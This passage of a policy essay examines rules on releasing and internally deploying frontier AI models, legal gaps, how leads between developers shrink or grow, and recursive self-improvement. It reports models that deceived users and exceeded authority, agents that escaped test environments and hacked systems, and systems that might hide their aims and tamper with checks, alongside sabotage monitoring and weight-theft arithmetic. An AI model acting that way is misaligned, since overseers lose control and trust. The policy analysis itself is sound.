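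The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a model can be dangerous for two different reasons. It may do things its developer never asked for, or it may help a customer who wants to make a biological weapon. A developer can reduce the risk from customers by letting only known employees use the model, but this doesn't reduce the risk from the model's own aims. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon are also too weak to catch AI agents sabotaging the next model. But a company could be good at catching misuse and bad at catching sabotage, because a misuse classifier looks for forbidden subjects in conversations with strangers, while a monitor inside the company has to detect sabotage in ordinary-looking code.

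His argument therefore fits some of the year's cases much better than others. GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit to sell because it deceived people and exceeded its authority, and those faults would also have made it a poor choice if OpenAI had wanted to use it to design its successor. Anthropic's November pause is different because the company blamed its misuse classifiers. Weak classifiers are a good reason to keep a model from the public, but much less reason to keep it from the company's own researchers.

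#### Misuse and copying

Critics of release can also point to the number of users. If ten million people have access to a model and one in a million is malicious and skilled enough to get past its safeguards, ten people will do so. Patel accepts that determined users are a problem, and his rule lets developers take as long as they need to build filters before release. If nobody can build good enough filters, the rule would indefinitely bar developers from using the model to build its successor. Patel could accept that, since he considers this use more dangerous than public use.

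The rule would also give a racing company a new reason to release too early. At present, a developer can spend an extra month improving its filters while its researchers keep using the model. Under Patel's rule, that month would delay the start of the 90 days. An outside body would probably have to decide when the filters were good enough, or the rule could increase the misuse its critics fear.

Releasing a model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to build their next model while American companies waited. That would stop rivals from using the model for that research, but not from training on its answers to other questions.

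The same concession reduces how much anyone can learn from the 90 days. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research only if Fable had also been available to the public. Customers might discover within a week that Fable gives dishonest answers about its own work, but they are less likely to discover how Mythos behaves when it has fewer restrictions and can change the code that trains the next model.

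### Waiting without releasing

Patel was amending a proposal in Amodei's essay. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests that a company that develops a significantly more capable frontier model should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier".

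Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these waits would slow AI down, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The table gives his median estimates for the two waits that he modelled:

| | Patel's rule | Amodei's proposal | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a model may help build its successor | at least 90 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
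| Public release required | yes | no | no |
| Who has to comply | the whole industry | frontier developers, by law | Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Delay to full automation of AI research | no estimate | about 2 months | about 2 weeks |
| Delay to automation of nearly all office work | no estimate | about 3.5 to 5 months | about 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the assumptions behind them are generous. For Amodei's proposal, Lifland assumed the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. As worded, the proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid the rule by advancing in small steps. For the trial, he assumed Anthropic would continue it throughout the period of rapid progress.

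By the same method, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but uses better techniques. Waiting two weeks before using each new model for research therefore seems to slow progress more than delaying a single training run by six weeks.

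Amodei's waiting period would do little to prevent hoarding. For 90 days a developer could not use its new model to improve the next one, but it could use the model to trade shares or design drugs, and it would not have to disclose that the model existed. Patel's rule also leaves a gap, since a developer could keep a model forever by never using it for AI research. But few developers would give up using their best models for AI research, so his rule would probably force most of them to release those models eventually.

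Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. He believes that learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the risk cannot become very small without an international agreement. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months and thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build superintelligent AI first. Both think slowing down helps, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs.

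### What the law says about internal deployment

A rule about how companies use unreleased models works only if someone can tell which models they use. Existing law gives regulators some of that information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Kwon and Casper compare the two laws, which have nearly identical provisions on internal use.

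The California and New York laws both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But large developers have separate duties for models they use themselves. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and they must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter and report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

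Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The first is that neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear which uses they cover. If 50 engineers try out a new model in March and the whole company relies on it by June, the trial became extensive use at some point, but the laws do not specify whether that depends on the number of users, the hours or the importance of the work.

A second gap is that disclosures can go out of date, because internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more internal tools. By March the model could do much more than it could when the company assessed it. Each company decides when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, and it might judge each change too small. Public products change less often because customers complain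 when an update breaks their software.

The third gap is that regulators depend on companies for their information. New York will require large developers to register every two years, so officials will know which companies to ask, but California has no register. California protects employees who report dangers only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and New York's law has no such protection. The quarterly summaries need not include the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

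A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights. The penalty for refusing is a ban on releasing the model, so a developer with no plans to release it would lose nothing by refusing.

#### Europe

Pistillo finds several ways the European Union's AI Act could apply to internal deployment, which the Act does not mention by name. The Act covers companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying one for their own use in the Union. It might therefore cover an American developer that gave its Dublin office access to an unreleased system. It could even apply to a system that runs only in California, if staff in Europe use its output.

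General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because it regulates them once a company places them "on the market". A model used only by its maker seems not to meet that condition, but the Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Developers that want a model to do useful research usually connect it to tools and computers, which makes it part of such a system.

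The preamble also contains an exception that might cover a developer that keeps its model to itself. The duties for models do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A developer that used its model only to trade with its own money might argue that it met both conditions, but the argument would be harder to make if it used the model to build its next commercial product.

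The Act also exempts AI that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and research that serves a product. On his reading, a laboratory could train a deliberately deceptive model to study deception without coming under the Act, but a company using its best model to speed up development of the next one would not be exempt. A separate provision exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, which leaves room for argument about when a system has moved from testing to real work.

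Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said on December 4 that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers think the research exemption means the Act does not cover such tests.

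The answer also affects how much regulators see. Kwon and Casper note that the EU mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes when a system is used only internally. A detailed report on a model's capabilities is due only when the model goes on the market. If Pistillo is right that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, regulators should be able to get the detailed report too.

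### Disclosure without release

Kokotajlo's compromise would inform the public about internal models without releasing them. His AI Futures Project essay predicts that in a secret project only a few dozen people would check whether the newest AI systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Both groups would be in a hurry, and the leaders would have reasons to believe all was well.

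He thinks this is especially dangerous because some failures are hard to detect. Somebody will eventually notice if a system gives wrong answers about tax law, but a system that has learned to conceal what it is trying to do may also interfere with the checks. Once the system has broad access and exceeds human abilities, a single failure of that kind could be catastrophic.

Employees who object may not be able to help. Kokotajlo expects a developer to tell the White House early and justify secrecy on national security grounds. A president who already supported the project would then probably see a whistleblower as a traitor. In that case, a state law protecting employees who report dangers would give them little protection when they most needed it.

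*Beware delaying public deployment* also warns against a wide gap between public and internal models, because AI may then advance faster than society can understand it and react. It adds that a government that waits until a company wants to release a dangerous system will probably act too late, since the company will already have made the crucial decisions internally.

Kokotajlo proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's internal models reach certain scores on standard tests, it would publish its best internal results and its argument that the models are safe, and let its employees criticise that argument openly without asking permission. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He guesses that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into looking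 for problems.

This plan avoids much of the misuse risk in Patel's rule because the developer would choose the users and could monitor them. It would be harder to carry out than Anthropic's current arrangement. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can look at the models much more closely than an academic with a monitored account can, but there are few of them, and they work inside the company they are judging.

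Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let some dangerous people learn about new capabilities sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk, since foreign intelligence services will probably learn of the project anyway. This is a good argument about China but a weaker one about small criminal groups, which have no intelligence services. Still, a published test score would not give criminals the model or instructions for building one, and it would give a regulator with the power to demand information a reason to use that power.

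## How a lead shrinks

A test score alone can help a rival by showing that something can be done. In November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier program, and for months outsiders knew only roughly how it worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team still came close to reproducing it within seven months.

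Once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the effort won't be wasted and assign many people to it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, spread in the same way. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, a little over four months later. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump.

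A hint tells rivals that a capability exists, but they still have to find the method and train a model. If training takes three months, a rival that guesses the method on the day of the announcement will finish three months later, and by then the leader will have made further progress.

### Discovery, departures and theft

A rival can also discover the method independently. Leading developers read the same research, buy similar chips and hire from the same universities, so they often work on the same problem at the same time. After a rival's discovery, the first developer is no longer the only one that knows how to build the system, but it keeps exclusive use until the rival has trained its own.

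Epoch AI doubts that independent discovery helps poorer developers much. Most of the computing power at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Between companies of similar size, independent discovery is probably the hardest channel for a leader to block, because the leader has no control over it.

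Employees who change jobs take their knowledge of the method with them. They also know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. But researchers move in both directions, and the richest companies pay best. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. Job changes may therefore do more to keep the leading companies level with one another than to help others catch up.

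Theft of the weights is the fastest way for a lead to shrink, since a thief with enough chips can use the model at once, though the thief doesn't learn how to build the next one. Weights have leaked before. In March 2023, somebody posted those of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers.

Model weights are large and therefore slow to copy, which gives a developer some protection against theft. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take about six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes 26 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

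Attackers' tools improved in 2026. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven. In an October test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

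The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models started with access to it. A frontier developer is a much harder target and can defend itself with better models than the attacker has. Insiders can also steal secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly involved with companies in China.

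### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. It ends the rival's exclusive use of at least the abilities those answers reveal, without giving away the weights or the original training method.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by training smaller open-weight models on R1's output. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of difficult school mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output can be enough for distillation, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

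Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a frontier model with several times less computing. That would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing but not remove it. The savings seem larger on particular benchmarks than across a broad range of work. Models also learn to reason partly by trial and error, and a developer that copies a model has to build and pay for that training itself.

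Kimi K3 may show that distillation copies some skills better than others. In July it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never turned one into full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense, because American models build web pages for anyone who asks but have safeguards against writing attacks, so a copier can collect far fewer examples of attacks. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put more work into web design, which public rankings reward.

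American companies and officials treat distillation as a major reason China is close behind. Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and to loopholes in US export controls on chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls distillation a national security threat. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique. The Fudan paper lists the American response since April: a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

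Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and the public data can't settle it. Scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025, Chinese models' scores on one popular index had risen faster than American models' scores, although Chinese developers had less computing power. Large-scale copying would produce that pattern, but so would training aimed at the tests in the index. If Anthropic's new defences work as well as it reports, Chinese models trained in 2027 should provide better evidence.

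### Cheaper computing

Catching up also gets easier over time, because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $255 million next year and $17 million in three years.

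Most of that saving comes from better methods. A developer with the cheaper chips but not the better methods would still pay about $364 million after three years. Cheaper computing therefore gives access mainly to followers who already have the weights or know how to train the model, like the universities in the earlier example, which lacked only chips.

### When nothing is for sale

A developer that sells nothing and announces nothing closes only some of these channels:

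| Channel | What the leader loses | Open if the leader sells and announces nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Exclusive knowledge that the capability exists | Only through leaks |
| Independent discovery | Exclusive knowledge of the method, then exclusive use | Yes |
| Staff who move | Exclusive knowledge of the method | Yes |
| Theft | Exclusive hold on the weights, and exclusive use if the thief has enough chips | Yes |
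| Distillation | Exclusive use | No |
| Cheaper computing | Exclusive use, if a follower has the weights or the method | Yes |

Leaks are likely in a company with thousands of employees, as the Axios interviews about unreleased models showed. Stealing the weights becomes somewhat harder, because a company with no customers needs fewer copies of them and can keep them off its cloud partners' machines.

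Closing off distillation could lengthen a lead considerably. Suppose that distillation saves a follower two-thirds of the computing it would otherwise need, and that better chips, better methods and a growing budget multiply its effective computing by ten each year. Without distillation, the follower would need just under six months to make up the difference, which is about as long as many estimates of the whole lag between leaders and followers.

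### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

| Estimate | Follower | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General ability | 4 |
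| Separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open-weight models | Public questions | 4 to 6 |
| The same analysis | Open-weight models | Private questions | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

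Some of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the data and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the time. Under this lenient test, the lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

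The score gap suggests an even longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, so the same index supports estimates from four to seven months.

The choice of questions affects the measured lag even more. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them, but they can't do this with questions they have never seen. The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. This lag was almost twice as long on private questions as on public ones. Part of the difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies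 to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation lowers the score. But most real work resembles a private test, since the model hasn't been trained on the problems it will face, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to how useful the models are.

Followers also catch up sooner on some kinds of work than on others. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on narrow cyber tasks, where it matched one from February, and seven months behind on long, multi-step attacks, where it matched one from the previous November. scaling01 put Kimi K3 less than two months behind on an index weighted towards coding and office-style tasks.

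Some reports measure the lead in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Closing it could take a week or a year, depending on how hard the last 3% is.

#### China and the United States

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by between four and 14 months. In July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Kimi K3 had ended this pattern. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. The cyber results and scaling01's estimate of about five months are both evidence against a gap that small.

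The newest estimate points the other way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote on November 27 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months is the top of a forecast, not a measured average, and it is well within the range since 2023. It fits Epoch AI's judgment in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because Chinese developers would struggle to get enough chips.

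If an American company kept its best model to itself, its nearest rival would probably be another American company, and Amodei estimates that such rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. The lag between China and the United States is therefore a poor guide to how long one company could remain the only user of a new capability.

#### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates miss unreleased models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its estimate of the lag too short.

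The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the starting date. In July, Scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview around December 23, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model on April 7. The lag would be almost ten months if measured from February 24, when Anthropic's staff first had some version of the model, and six and a half months if measured from the launch of Fable 5 on June 9.

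Hoarding would make the published figures misleading. If the leader stopped releasing models, the best public model would stop improving while followers caught up to it, and the measured lag would shrink towards zero even if the real lead was growing. Scaling01 thinks something like this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success, since American companies were holding back their strongest models at the time.

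### Diminishing returns to scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will end up close to the leaders even if the leaders outspend them by more every year, because each extra dollar spent on training improves a model less than the dollar before it.

They judge a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Lower is better. From earlier research they take the rule

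*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is the loss that remains however much a developer spends, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the rest.

Now suppose that two developers each train a model for $1,000, which bought roughly the best available in 2017. The small developer spends $1,000 on every later model. The leader multiplies its spending by almost 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods. The formula then gives:

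| Years later | Leader's spending on a model | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | about $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | about $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | about $196 billion | 0.03 |

The advantage peaks after a little over three years and then declines, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. Under an older version of the scaling rule, the advantage still peaks, but after about ten years.

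The assumption that both developers get the same methods matters most for hoarding. If the leader keeps its methods secret and the small developer gets only the cheaper chips, the leader's advantage after ten years is 0.49 instead of 0.09. The advantage still shrinks eventually, but much later and from a higher peak. How quickly it shrinks therefore depends heavily on whether methods are shared, and a hoarding developer would try to stop that sharing.

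With shared methods, the capability gap shrinks, but the small developer still falls further behind in time. After ten years, it needs over nine more years to reach the loss the leader already has. So the argument is reassuring only if the remaining difference in loss doesn't matter.

Gundlach and colleagues accept that a small difference in loss might mean a large difference in usefulness. Elementary arithmetic makes up a tiny share of human writing, so learning it barely changes a model's average loss, but a model that can add is much more useful than one that can't. Small differences also build up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time. In competition, a slight edge can be worth even more, because the faster sprinter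 wins the race and the better forecaster takes the trading profit.

Training has also changed since the formula was worked out. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now do much of their training by trial and error, which can teach a model things that no human has written, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for this kind of training. The result might also fail if AI speeds up the leader's research faster than followers can catch up.

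The evidence that a lead shrinks is stronger for running models than for training them. Among models sold at a fixed low price, the gap to the best model has closed quickly. Epoch AI similarly found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the frontier within a year, but people can use such models only if someone releases them. Among models of a fixed small size, the gap has stayed constant or grown, though the data are thin.

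### Three historical secrets

The Chamberlens, a family of French Protestant surgeons in London, invented an obstetric forceps in about 1600 and kept it to themselves for more than a century. They used it in difficult births and hid it even from their patients. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris. The obstetrician François Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis, and Chamberlen failed to deliver the child. A few years later he announced in the preface to a midwifery textbook that his family had a way to manage such births, but did not explain it. Other practitioners were using forceps by the time Edmund Chapman described the instrument in print in 1733.

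The Chamberlens sold the results of their tool without handing it over, as an AI company does when it sells access. Readers of the preface had a hint that such a method was possible, yet the secret lasted another 60 years. However, few people were looking for it, and only relatives with a shared income to protect knew it. An AI developer has thousands of employees who can leave, and rivals that spend billions of dollars looking for the same methods.

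Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, lost its exclusive knowledge of public-key cryptography much sooner. This technique lets people who have never met send each other secret messages, because each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea in the United States in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in December 1997, 20 years after outsiders had matched it.

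Others discovered the idea independently, without stealing it, getting a leak or copying GCHQ's output. An AI developer that sells nothing could lose its lead the same way. GCHQ also made little use of its lead, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. AI differs in how quickly a discovery can be put to use. Anyone who understood the published method could program it, but a rival who learns how to build a frontier model still needs the chips, the data and months of training.

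The American atomic monopoly is closer to AI in this respect, because knowledge alone wasn't enough to build a bomb. The United States tested its first bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949, just over four years later. Almost every channel for catching up was open to the Soviet Union. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and the US government published a general account of the project within a week. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents details of the design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. Soviet scientists also did their own research. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved them only a year or two, because they also had to find uranium and build reactors.

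Officials disagreed about how long the American nuclear lead would last as widely as analysts now disagree about AI. In 1944 the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought another country could catch up in three or four years, while Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later spoke of up to 20. In 1948 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The United States stayed ahead after the first Soviet test. By the end of 1949 it had about 170 bombs, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to produce them.

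Like uranium in the nuclear arms race, advanced chips are a scarce material that one side can try to keep from the other. But someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it, whereas a spy with a complete bomb design still had to build everything in it. An AI developer can also use its best model to help develop the next one, an advantage that a stock of bombs didn't give its owner.

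## How a lead could grow

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival when its newest model starts doing research and makes the developer's research five times as fast. In the next four months, the developer makes as much progress as would previously have taken 20 months. The rival needs those four months to reach the point where the leader's research sped up, so by then it is 20 months behind, measured at the old pace.

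If the rival's own model then speeds up its research fivefold too, the capability gap stops growing. The gap is now five times its original size, but the lead time is still four months. The lead time grows only if the rival does not get the speed-up, perhaps because it has too few chips. The rival would then need 20 months to reach the leader's current level, and every month the leader would pull ahead by another four months' worth of progress at the old pace.

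### Hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for a decisive lead without a sudden jump started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the transition would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. It ran roughly as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered the world.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months gives the same advantage.
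3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could have one.
4. The project could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.
5. So one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage during a gradual transition.

Kokotajlo supported the first premise with military history. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A difficulty for the fourth premise is that Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, although it passed laws against exporting it. Kokotajlo replied that a company can keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy can, and would have to do so for only a few years. He also saw no reason why faster research would make spies work 10 to 100 times as fast or investors lose patience 10 to 100 times as soon.

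Christiano objected that a project that keeps its technology to itself still has to buy chips, energy and other companies' inventions. In a fast-growing economy, savings buy a shrinking share of what is for sale, so projects that sell their technology will outgrow one that relies on savings. Kokotajlo accepted that this could shrink a company's lead, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to fund a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

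Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had also confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he thought none of his critics had noticed. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both equally, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks.

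Suppose a rival gains about ten ideas a month, nearly all from public research, and the leader has 30 secret ideas. The leader is then three months ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival can find 30 ideas in nine days, so the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

One commenter asked whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In that case, a general speed-up would neither weaken nor help the leader. A developer that could not dominate the world with 30 secret ideas before the speed-up still could not do so afterwards.

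The corrected argument works best when the leader produces much of the progress itself and keeps it to itself. In the fivefold example, all of the extra speed came from the leader's own model. Kokotajlo guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough.

### When AI improves AI

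Recursive self-improvement could give a developer that kind of private speed-up, because its AI systems would do the research that produces more capable ones. How long the speed-up lasts depends on whether these systems get better at research faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this for improvements in software alone, with no additional chips, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

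Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI systems. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Because each doubling also doubles the workforce, the next one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1 even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

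Here are the lengths of five successive doublings, starting from the six months that Eth and Davidson give as the recent pace:

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

At the starting pace, a developer four months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. By the fifth doubling, the same four-month lead makes its software 3.2 times as efficient if *r* is 1.5, but only 1.15 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7.

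Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Training a new model takes months, which would slow each round of improvement, but they thought developers could find ways around that delay.

#### The shortage of chips

Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips. If a developer has a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting for experiments to run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

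*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives some rough figures. Each year, software became about three times as efficient, while the leading laboratories used about 3.7 times as much computing power and 2.3 times as much research labour. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third, *r* is just under 1. But in a software explosion only the labour grows, so *r* falls to about a third of that. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last, and the explosion would fizzle out almost at once.

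Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, but it helps less if researchers have to test their ideas at full size, because frontier models keep growing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, focuses on whether a laboratory can replace experiments with more thinking. An intelligence explosion requires that it can, and that new ideas do not become too hard to find.

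Whitfill and Wu fitted their model to data from four leading laboratories. Labour could easily replace computing power in their basic version, but not in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The existing data are therefore too limited to settle the question. A laboratory could learn more by giving its research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results, one of the experiments that critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have proposed.

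A developer can also buy more chips. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* points out that steady exponential growth in chips speeds up AI progress but cannot turn it into an explosion. Such growth can still help a leader if its stock of chips grows faster than its rival's.

### How much AI speeds up research now

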